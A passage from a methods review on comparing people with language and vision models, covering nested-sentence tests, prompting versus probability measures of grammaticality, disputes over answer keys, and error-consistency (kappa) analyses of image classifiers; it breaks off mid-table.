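Lampinen's retest still compared Italian readers with English models. Lakretz and colleagues had tried two Italian transformers, but these did poorly even on the easier nested sentences and were probably trained too little to be informative.

The tasks also differed, because the students looked for mistakes and could wait until the end of the sentence to respond, while the model had to choose a verb immediately. The experimenters counted an error only when a student missed a wrong verb, so a student who called every sentence incorrect would have had a perfect score. A miss rate of 50% is therefore not equivalent to choosing the wrong verb half the time. The students also saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back, while a transformer can use every earlier word when it chooses the verb.

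People and models also differ in how much language they have been exposed to before the test. Lakretz and colleagues estimate that their recurrent network was trained on about 80 million words and punctuation marks, while a child hears fewer than 30 million words in its first three years. They considered this a fair comparison because nested sentences are rare in both. Lampinen leaves open whether a model like Chinchilla could learn these structures from a human amount of experience. The retest undermines the claim that transformers cannot process nested sentences as reliably as people, but it does not show that transformers learn to do so from as little language.

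### Newer models on nested sentences

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models newer than GPT-2 and Chinchilla the same questions about difficult sentences. One type of sentence had two levels of centre embedding, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People answered 32% of the questions about these sentences correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% correctly and Meta's largest Llama model answered 88% correctly.

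Practice was closer to equal in this study. People did two practice items and then answered a question about a single test sentence. The models saw four worked examples, none of which contained the difficult structures. But people still saw the sentences one word at a time, and any answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. The 32% therefore reflects slow answers as well as misunderstandings.

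In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences with up to six levels of nesting. The questions ranged from who did an action to what caused an event. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. From the third level on, the models did better on average on sentences about plausible events, such as a spider catching a fly, than on sentences with the same structure about implausible ones, such as a bicycle taxiing like a plane.

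The paper contrasts this steady decline with an erratic human pattern. On plausible sentences, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at one to four levels. But each percentage comes from three volunteers who answered six questions about a single sentence. The rise at the fourth level could come from an easier sentence or three better readers, so these numbers are weak evidence of how people differ from models.

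Neither study repeated the original test of singular and plural verbs with matched practice. Madhusudan and colleagues cite Hardt (2025), who found that GPT-4 remained accurate up to three or four levels of nesting. All of these models have since been superseded, but the results for GPT-5 and o3 show that some transformers can answer questions about doubly nested sentences.

### Whose performance counts as human?

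A human score depends on who took the test and how hard they tried. The three human groups above differed widely. Lakretz and colleagues' students worked for course credit in two 45-minute sessions, which gave them plenty of time to learn and to get tired. Amouyal and colleagues recruited native English speakers online, paid them £0.30 each for less than two minutes' work, and gave each person one test sentence to prevent fatigue and learning. Madhusudan and colleagues used 24 volunteers.

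Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, criticize machine learning papers for often giving little detail about such choices. Some widely used language benchmarks reported a human score without saying how many people took the test or how the researchers recruited them. One paper that reported better-than-human image classification compared its model with a single person.

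Researchers should decide in advance whether they want novices or experts, and exclude members of their own team. A pilot study can show whether people understand the task and whether the pay is fair for the time it takes. Online participants may be distracted, so the test should include attention checks and some trials with obvious answers. Researchers should also ask participants how demanding they found the task, and report how much their scores varied.

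Cowley and colleagues applied this advice to a test of learning from one example. They paid 134 online participants about $15 an hour to sort computer-generated objects into classes. The objects were meaningless, so nobody could rely on past experience. Participants saw five examples of each of five classes and one example of a new class. They also saw blurred reminders during the test, because the researchers did not want to measure memory.

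| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials, five examples | 95% | 93% |
| Easy trials, one example | 96% | 54% |
| Hard trials, five examples | 72% | 80% |
| Hard trials, one example | 70% | 37% |

Cowley and colleagues took great care over the human side of the test, but people's apparent advantage in learning from one example may reflect the network's labelling program more than neural networks in general. The program labelled each new object by finding the most similar stored examples, which put a class with one stored example at a disadvantage against classes with five. They attribute the drop in the network's performance to this imbalance.

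Good practice in human experiments also leaves open how much help people should get, because that depends on the research question. Testing paid volunteers who see each word once and have five seconds to answer is a poor way to find out whether people can understand doubly nested sentences at all. It is a better way to find out what happens in ordinary reading, when people rarely stop to analyse a sentence.

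### Thinking time

Many newer language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often control how much they write. This reasoning budget is a test condition, just as a time limit is for people.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that more time and memory help people with deeply nested sentences, but that there is no reason to think they would change how language models behave. Evidence now suggests otherwise for models that can reason before answering. Madhusudan and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the hardest questions about plausible six-level sentences from 18% to 59%. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on doubly nested sentences rose from 25% to 86% with reasoning. However, a very small Qwen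 model got worse when it reasoned, so extra reasoning helps only models that can use it.

The reasoning budget can also change how a model compares with people. Amouyal and colleagues included sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and asked whether the man hunted the deer (the correct answer was no). People got 13% of such questions right. GPT-5 got 32% right at low reasoning effort, and its score was 55 points higher at high effort. At low effort, GPT-5 seems to make the same mistake as people, though somewhat less often, while at high effort it mostly avoids it.

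Some researchers switch reasoning off to match human conditions. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) adapted five classic psychology experiments in which people have to respond quickly or see the material only briefly. They left out reasoning models and did not ask other models to reason step by step, partly to make the comparison fairer. They also varied the wording and layout of each prompt in 30 ways so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing.

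A model with reasoning switched off still does not have human limits. In one experiment, people can typically repeat a list of about seven digits, while the models repeated lists of 50 almost perfectly. In another, people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes from time to time. They get 70% to 80% right, while the models got at most 44%. The human figures came from earlier studies in which people saw real cards, whereas the models read text descriptions. A model without reasoning may therefore have far more memory than a person under time pressure but less chance to work out a new rule.

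Seconds of human time can't be converted at a fixed rate into tokens, the pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. Madhusudan and colleagues describe a question about an implausible sentence that Claude answered correctly after 601 tokens of reasoning and DeepSeek after 3,498, so the same token budget would not have been equivalent even for these two models. Researchers can instead test models at several token budgets and people at several time limits, much as Ollikka and colleagues varied viewing times for rotated objects. Amouyal and colleagues varied the effort of their reasoning models but gave people only one time limit, so their results do not show how well people would understand the same sentences if they could reread them and think for a minute.

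## Matching how an answer is obtained and scored

In the dispute over nested sentences, students reported the mistakes they noticed, while researchers inferred the models' verb choices from probabilities. Anyone who studies grammar in language models has to choose between asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical and comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences. The same model can look incompetent by one method and nearly perfect by the other. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups started from the same 80 English sentences and drew opposite conclusions.

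### Asking and measuring

A researcher can ask a language model for a judgment with a prompt such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and score the reply, much as in an experiment with people. A researcher can also measure the probability the model gives a sentence, without needing a reply. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence. Because this number is tiny, researchers usually use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisals of the words add up to the surprisal of the sentence.

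A sentence's probability alone is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Length and plausibility also affect probability. "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", from Futrell's (2026) lecture *What can language models tell us about language?*, is grammatical but has a probability of only about 2⁻⁹⁰.

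Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature being tested. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Everything before the verb is the same, so a model that has learned agreement should assign a higher probability to "are". A model that favours "are" in every sentence would also pass this test, so a careful test adds "The key to the cabinet" with the same two verbs. A model that always favours one verb then gets only half the pairs right.

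Grammar can have a small effect on a sentence's probability compared with word choice. According to Futrell, GPT-2 assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

### The original test

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical. Their 80 sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. One ungrammatical sentence, about a stolen trophy and an athlete hired by a restaurant, lacked the verb for what the athlete had done with the trophy. The team gave each sentence ten times to three OpenAI models, ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3). Eighty native English speakers answered the same question. Each saw the ten sentences for one phenomenon,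 ten times each in random order, plus some attention checks.

The models were right 57% of the time. They did not differ significantly from people on the grammatical sentences, but people were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones.

The three models had similar accuracy but behaved quite differently. Half the sentences were grammatical, so we can use each model's accuracy and share of yes answers to calculate how often it accepted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

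| Model | Answered yes | Correct | Accepted grammatical sentences | Accepted ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% |

davinci3 did very well on the grammatical sentences because it said yes to almost everything. Dentella and colleagues checked this with d′, a measure that separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from a general leaning towards one answer. By that measure the three models were equally weak. A leaning towards yes is not peculiar to machines, since people also tend to say yes whatever the truth is, as *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* points out. But the people in this experiment still rejected most of the ungrammatical sentences.

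The models were also inconsistent. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer, out of a maximum of five. People became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated, but the models did not become more consistent.

This inconsistency is hard to interpret. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, note that a model's consistency depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks among likely replies. If a model gives "yes" a fixed probability of 80% and the software draws replies at those odds, the model will answer no about twice in ten tries even though nothing in it has changed. People, however, may remember what they answered a few minutes earlier. Inconsistency still does not explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues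 kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%.

### Pairs, and the same question again

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" tests whether it knows what that phrase means as well as whether it has learned the grammar. They wrote a counterpart to each sentence that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. On this measure, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except centre embedding.

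People had also done badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% correct. Guessing would be expected to give 50%, but the result comes from ten people and ten sentences, so they may just have been guessing.

The differences in surprisal also predicted which sentences people would accept. For each sentence, Hu and colleagues subtracted its counterpart's surprisal from its own and compared the result with the share of people who had called the sentence grammatical. The correlation was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3, so people were more likely to accept sentences that had lower surprisal than their counterparts.

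These are strong correlations, but half the sentences were grammatical and half were not. A model that only distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences would also produce a strong correlation, even if it could not predict which of two ungrammatical sentences people find worse. The letter's figures do not show whether the correlations reflect more than that distinction.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models' replies were unrestricted. They reran the test on the models with the exact text people had seen, including the instruction to answer C or N. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci2, but davinci3 still scored near chance. The open-ended format therefore seems to explain davinci3's yes-bias, but not its failure to recognise ungrammatical sentences when asked. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo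 and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, and both scored higher than people by the original answer key.

This rerun is the best-matched comparison in the exchange, because people and models judged single sentences with the same instructions and the same two answers. It shows that some language models can do what the original three could not, but it does not change the result for those older models. The list of sentences was online by then, so it could have been in the newer models' training data, and people still had the advantage of seeing each sentence ten times.

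### Can one threshold separate good sentences from bad?

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered in *Reply to Hu et al* that the pair test had changed the task. People had judged single sentences, while the models were scored on comparing two. Whether a sentence is grammatical does not depend on another sentence. More than half of the sentences in the pair test were also new, and nobody had tested people on the pairs.

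They argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, a surprisal threshold should separate the ungrammatical sentences above it from the grammatical ones below. The most accurate threshold they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. Davinci3 scored 56% when asked, 58% with a threshold and close to the maximum on pairs.

The lack of human data on pairs matters because people, too, might have done better on pairs, perhaps even on centre embedding. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, cites evidence that choosing between two sentences is also a more powerful test for people than judging one.

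The threshold test is less convincing. One of the grammatical sentences had 26 words, with two nested clauses between "The ancient manuscript" and "was missing a page". The answer key marked the much shorter "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical. Every additional word adds surprisal, so a threshold low enough to exclude the second sentence would almost certainly exclude the first too.

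Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out why this happens even in a model that has learned the grammar well. In their theory, a speaker has a message m to express and usually expresses it grammatically, but with a small probability ε makes an error. The probabilities of the two sentences in a well-matched pair are then roughly

P(grammatical) ≈ P(m)

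P(ungrammatical) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

where A is a factor that the theory treats as constant across pairs. Dividing one by the other removes P(m), so the comparison within a pair depends only on the error. Between pairs, P(m) can vary enormously.

Suppose that a common message has a surprisal of 30 bits and a rare one has 50, and that an error adds 8.

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 30 bits | 38 bits |
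| Rare message | 50 bits | 58 bits |

The grammatical sentence is less surprising in both pairs, so the model scores 100% on the pair test. But no single threshold can classify all four sentences correctly, because the ungrammatical version of the common message is less surprising than the grammatical version of the rare one.

The team tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, when the grammatical sentence in a pair was improbable, its ungrammatical partner tended to be improbable too. The difference in probability within a pair also correlated with how much better people had rated the grammatical sentence. This comparison always subtracts the ungrammatical sentence's value from the grammatical one's, so it avoids the problem with the correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 and is better evidence that probabilities follow degrees of human acceptance.

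The team then pooled English sentences and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by probability alone, with and without corrections for length and word frequency. They scored the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence gets a better score than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation. No measure exceeded 0.75, compared with about 80% accuracy on minimal pairs. The pooled sentences and the pairs were not exactly the same, but the two figures are on the same scale, and the gap may be as small as five points. Correcting for length helped, which suggests that the threshold of 60% or 58% had understated how much a single sentence's probability reveals.

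Some pairs are badly matched. A model might assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" only because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". But a defender of pairs could misuse the theory by blaming every failure on bad matching, so researchers need a measure of matching that does not depend on the model's score. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues used the distance between the two sentences' meanings, estimated by a separate program. In English, the model's probability differences agreed less with people's ratings as that distance grew, as the theory predicts. In Chinese, there was no clear decline.

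A more basic objection remains even when conditions are matched. Models learn to predict text, in which grammatical constructions are more common than ungrammatical ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) therefore says it is unclear whether a difference in probability reflects grammaticality or only likelihood.

Using a model's internal activity may help with judging single sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take this activity as input, to label sentences as grammatical or not. The probes judged sentences one at a time, so they meet the requirement that a judgment should not need a pair of sentences. They were more accurate than the models' own answers in every model and dataset tested. But a probe learns from labelled examples, which the people in these experiments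 did not get. A probe also shows only that a model's activity contains information about grammar, not whether the model uses it.

### When the question is the obstacle

For a language model, the question itself can be an auxiliary demand. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer a question that uses the word. Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared prompting with direct probability measurement in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using three kinds of question in English and Chinese. They found that models generally did worse when prompted than when their probabilities were measured directly.

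Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined which models' performance is reduced most by auxiliary demands. They note that removing such a demand does not necessarily make a test easier in general. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but still test arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading.

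In their clearest experiment, which did not involve grammar, they gave 13 models short passages with the last word missing and measured the probability of the correct word. Then they put a question before each passage, asking which word was most likely to come next, and measured again. The correct word generally became less probable. These models learn to predict the next word, so the question itself must have caused the drop.

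To test grammar, Hu and Frank used the pairs based on Dentella and colleagues' sentences and 650 pairs from BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs. They either compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences or asked it which one was more grammatically correct. Both methods used pairs, which removed the mismatch that Leivada and colleagues criticized, and comparing probabilities still generally gave higher scores than asking. The advantage of probabilities in the original exchange therefore did not come only from replacing single sentences with pairs.

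The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap was smaller in the larger ones. This trend was clearer for word prediction than for grammar, where the evidence is thin (p = 0.046) and two of the five model families stayed close to chance at every size when asked. When Hu and Frank followed one model through its training, the probability it assigned to the correct last word levelled off early, while its performance on the question kept improving. They used only one wording for each question, so a better wording might have narrowed the gaps.

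Asking a model to choose an answer can also give better results than comparing probabilities. Pasternak tested 17 models on stress, which English speakers use to mark what matters in a sentence. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. On the 282 pairs, small models did better when Pasternak compared probabilities, but several larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose a sentence.

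Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write a word in capitals or bold type without a reason, so the formatting makes both sentences improbable, regardless of the question. When the sentences are already in the prompt, the model does not have to produce the odd formatting. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed words with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with probabilities. Measuring probabilities thus imposes its own auxiliary demand, that the test sentence resemble something the model would write.

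Pasternak compares the two methods to speaking and understanding. People can also be better at one than the other. On that view, there is no single correct way to measure a model's grammatical competence.

A model that can state a rule may still fail to use it. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a short explanation of the relevant rule, then added that explanation to the question. This helped small models in English, Chinese and Russian. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, it reduced their average gap to large models from 13.0 percentage points to 5.8. Like the examples in Lampinen's nested-sentence study, such help might remove an obstacle or supply part of the answer.

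### Preferences for "yes" and "A"

Some of what looks like poor knowledge is a preference for a particular answer. Models may favour whichever option comes first, so a test that always puts the grammatical sentence first could give a high score to a model that knows nothing about grammar. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair of sentences in both orders and reports how often the choice stays the same. Wording also affects answers, so *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) recommends varying how a question is framed, based on tests with moral dilemmas.

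Pasternak also ran each pair in both orders and summed the log probabilities separately for the right and wrong answers. If a model adds the same amount to the log probability of "A" in both orders, both totals rise by that amount and the preference cancels out.

The same arithmetic works for yes/no answers. A model gets a pair right if it leans more towards "yes" for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one, even if it answers yes to both. This would be a fairer way to score davinci3, which answered yes to nearly everything. But it turns two separate judgements into a comparison, which is what Leivada and colleagues objected to. They could reasonably say that a person who answers yes to both sentences gets one of them wrong, and that nobody measures whether one yes was slightly weaker.

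### Scoring odd replies

When a model can write freely, researchers have to decide what counts as an answer. Leivada and colleagues found that one model, told to answer C or N, had written "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and that Hu and colleagues had scored this as correct. The complaint is fair, since no experimenter would accept that answer from a person. But Leivada and colleagues give only this example and don't report how many similar cases there were. Hu and colleagues had set aside 4% of the answers from davinci2 and davinci3 as impossible to score, and had already reported that those two models performed near chance. Stricter scoring could change the conclusion only if such replies were common in GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.

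Researchers can also score answers too strictly. Goldberg and colleagues rescored free replies from a different experiment by a team that included Dentella and Leivada. One item said that Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary and asked, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer was no. A model answered yes, partly because Mary had taken part in the kissing, and was marked wrong. Two coders judged that the original team had scored 25% of the replies wrongly or ungenerously. Hu and Mahowald co-wrote this reanalysis, so it was not a neutral check. A scoring rule written before anyone saw the replies, and applied by people who did not know which system wrote them, would have prevented the dispute.

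The same study shows how much the human score can depend on the procedure. People got 85% of these questions right when they could look back at the statements and 73% when they could not. GPT-4 scored 81%, which is between the two.

### The answer key or human opinion?

All the accuracy figures in the exchange depend on an answer key that linguists wrote, and many native speakers disagreed with it. Hu and colleagues point out that 43% of participants accepted adverb sentences like the one about Gary, which are marked ungrammatical in the key. For another phenomenon, the sentences marked ungrammatical used "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do. Some participants agreed with the key there, while others accepted every sentence.

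Dentella and colleagues attribute some of people's errors to tiredness and distraction, but they also allow for differences between speakers. For example, they say sticklers might reject one of the grammatical sentences for using "who" instead of "whom". They also note that experimenters often tell people to judge by how they use the language, whatever the official rule says. But they asked their own participants only whether the sentence was "grammatically correct", which could lead people to apply rules from school.

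Goldberg and colleagues asked 120 people to rate seven sentences that the Dentella and Leivada team had used in the introduction to the other experiment. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average of 2.08 to "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which is grammatical according to the answer key, and 4.71 to "The key to the drawers are on the table", which is ungrammatical according to the answer key. Goldberg and colleagues count six sentences on which people disagreed with the answer key. But one of these averaged 3.76, slightly below the middle of the scale, which agrees with the answer key, so people disagreed with it on only five.

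The right standard depends on the claim. A company that sells a grammar checker wants a model that follows the key, but a researcher who claims that a model judges sentences as people do needs one whose judgments are divided on the Gary adverb sentences, as people's are. A model that rejects all such sentences scores 100% by the key, while people score 57%. The model's higher score comes entirely from disagreeing with the 43% who accepted them.

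Hu and colleagues' letter uses both standards. It bases the claim that models align with human judgements on correlations, and the claim that GPT-4 does better than people on scores against the key. Both can be true, since the first concerns surprisal in older models and the second concerns answers from a newer one. However, GPT-4's higher score against the key is not evidence that it agrees with people.

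The prompt can also determine which standard a model follows. Goldberg and colleagues wrote new sentences like the original seven, such as "Rats rats rat rat rats", and asked GPT-4o to rate them. It rated this sentence 2 out of 7 when given the instructions that people had received, and 7 when asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give. Its ratings as a linguist matched the key for five of the seven sentences.

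*Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) evaluates ChatGPT separately against laypeople and linguists. It compares ChatGPT's ratings of each sentence with laypeople's ratings of the same sentence. It also counts the phenomena for which ChatGPT rates the sentences linguists call grammatical above those they call ungrammatical.

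## Measuring whether errors fall on the same items

Once researchers have marked every answer right or wrong, they can check whether a person and a model miss the same items. Two accurate systems agree on most items even when their errors differ, so counting agreements is not enough. If each gets 95 of 100 items right and they have no errors in common, they still agree on 90. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 as a measure of how well two raters agree, and Geirhos and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to compare people with image classifiers.

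### Subtracting chance agreement

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 items. The person gets 80 right, so the person's accuracy p₁ is 0.8, and the model gets 70 right, so p₂ is 0.7. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, we would expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the items and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The sum is the chance agreement:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

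The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which both were in fact right or both wrong. Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency is 1 if the two systems miss exactly the same items, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

The person in the example makes 20 errors and the model makes 30, so κ depends only on how many they share.

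| Shared errors | Items on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 62 | 0 |
| 15 | 80 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 90 | 0.74 |

With 15 shared errors, the model correctly answers 81% of the items the person got right, but only 25% of those the person missed. This difference is large, even though the corresponding κ of 0.47 may seem modest.

The last row shows a limit. The two can't share more than 20 errors, because the person makes only 20. Even a model that misses every item the person misses has ten further errors of its own, which hold κ down to 0.74. Unequal accuracy therefore caps κ. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, work out the cap for any difference d between two accuracies:

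κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

When two accuracies differ by 10 percentage points, κ can be at most 0.80. The maximum falls to 0.45 for a 30-point difference and 0.12 for a 60-point difference. These maximums apply when the two accuracies are equally far above and below 50%. For other pairs, such as 80% and 70%, the maximum is lower.

The formula doesn't account for which wrong answer each system gives. It also counts items both systems get right, so the name "error consistency" is slightly misleading. Geirhos and colleagues chose the name because people and networks are often right, which makes their few errors the most informative about how they differ.

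In the earlier example with eight photographs, κ with the person is 1 for model A and −0.33 for model B. Model B's value is the lowest possible at those accuracies, but it is also the most likely result if model B's misses fell at random, so κ provides almost no information with so few items.

### Ten people and seventeen networks

Geirhos and colleagues reused pictures and human answers from an earlier experiment with ten people. To make the pictures, a computer turned ordinary images of objects on a white background into 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The correct answer is the shape, in this case "cat".

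People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which include many breeds of dog. The team used WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning, to find the ImageNet labels that belong to each of the 16 categories. They then averaged the network's probabilities for the labels in each category and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

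Sixteen of the seventeen networks were standard convolutional networks. The other, CORnet-S, is recurrent, meaning that it processes a picture in repeated steps rather than a single pass. Its designers modelled it on the brain and called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the pathway that handles object recognition. It had the top score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and behaviour of primates. CORnet-S would therefore be expected to be the most likely of the networks to make human-like errors. The table gives the results for cue conflict pictures, with ResNet-50 as an example of a standard network.

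| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50 (average) | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S (average) | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S agreed with ResNet-50 far more than with people. Every pair of people agreed with each other more than any person agreed with CORnet-S. AlexNet, a network from 2012, agreed with people slightly more than either of the other networks did, at 0.080. The networks' agreement with people was also close to zero on line drawings, but it was higher on silhouettes. In all three sets, networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another.

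Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. They argued that the same items should be hard for systems that use the same strategy, although shared errors would not prove a shared strategy.

### How much of the gap comes from accuracy?

People and networks had very different accuracies in this experiment, so the cap on κ matters. The study reports the accuracy of each person and network, so we can calculate the highest κ that ResNet-50 could have reached with an average person.

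| Pictures | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |

On line drawings, κ had to be close to zero, whichever pictures the network got right. On cue conflict pictures, ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible. People were right on roughly 90% of the pictures that ResNet-50 got right and 75% of those it got wrong. The study's description, "little above what can be expected by chance", fits the κ value but understates the overlap. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 both scored 18%, so the κ between them was not capped, and their 0.711 is not directly comparable with the other figures in the table.

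Qian and colleagues make the same criticism after reanalysing the line drawings. They say that differences in accuracy at least partly explain the low human–network values.

The difference between people and networks is real despite the cap. ResNet-50 got so few cue conflict pictures right because it mostly went by texture, while people mostly went by shape. That matters to whether networks see as people do, but accuracy already shows it. The purpose of calculating κ is to learn what accuracy leaves out, and with a cap of 0.12 it can add little.

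Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks that relied on shape to different degrees, because some had trained on pictures with altered textures. κ with people was 0.066 for the network that chose shape least often and 0.195 for the one that chose it most often. The difference may mean that the second network's errors were more like people's, but it could also come from higher accuracy, since networks that rely more on shape get more cue conflict pictures right, which raises the maximum possible κ.

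Qian and colleagues' second criticism concerns the high agreement between networks. Two networks that recognized nothing and always answered "bird" would be right on all the birds and wrong on everything else, so κ between them would be 1, although they shared only a bias toward one answer. Qian and colleagues found that averaging probabilities over ImageNet labels biased the real networks heavily toward some of the 16 categories, at least on line drawings. When they trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose, the networks' answers were spread more evenly, and κ between networks fell significantly.

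It is debatable which way of getting an answer is fairer. In a later paper, Geirhos and others defend averaging as the mathematically optimal way to go from many labels to a few, and point out that training a new classifier involves choices that could bias the result. The new classifier was also trained on some of the line drawings, and researchers who give networks that kind of practice should consider giving it to people too. On the other hand, if networks share a bias towards one category because of how their labels were converted, that bias doesn't reflect how they process images.

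Qian and colleagues also calculated κ for two macaques, using recordings from the monkeys' visual areas as they looked at 3,200 pictures. They trained the same kind of classifier on the monkeys' brain activity and on the networks' activity. On average, κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between a network and a monkey. The networks were no longer much more alike than the animals were, and the gap between networks and primates was smaller but remained. Two monkeys are a small sample, and "decisions" read from recordings of about a hundred neurons per animal are not the same as behaviour, but this comparison avoids the mapping of labels.

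### Fifty-two models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of pictures. The new sets included sketches, rotated pictures and pictures with varying noise, blur or contrast. Earlier work had measured human accuracy on twelve of the sets but shown different pictures to different people, which makes it impossible to calculate κ. The team therefore tested new people on identical pictures. The data cover 90 people and 85,120 trials.

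Each set had four to ten people, but each person completed between 160 and 1,280 trials. This is common in psychophysics, where researchers prefer testing a few people under tight control to testing many people online. The experimenters tested people's eyesight, fixed their distance from the screen, and gave them 320 practice trials, with feedback, on undistorted pictures. People received €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

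The team calculated κ between a model and each person separately within each condition, such as one level of noise, then averaged over people, then conditions, and finally the 17 sets. Pooling mild and heavy noise would have raised κ even if people and models had missed unrelated pictures at each level, because everyone does worse in heavy noise. The team left out the easiest condition of each graded set. They also left out all conditions in which people scored below 20%, because the errors of people who are guessing have no pattern to match.

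CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, had the highest κ with people. The table compares it with ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million extra images with computer-generated labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw agreement with people | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
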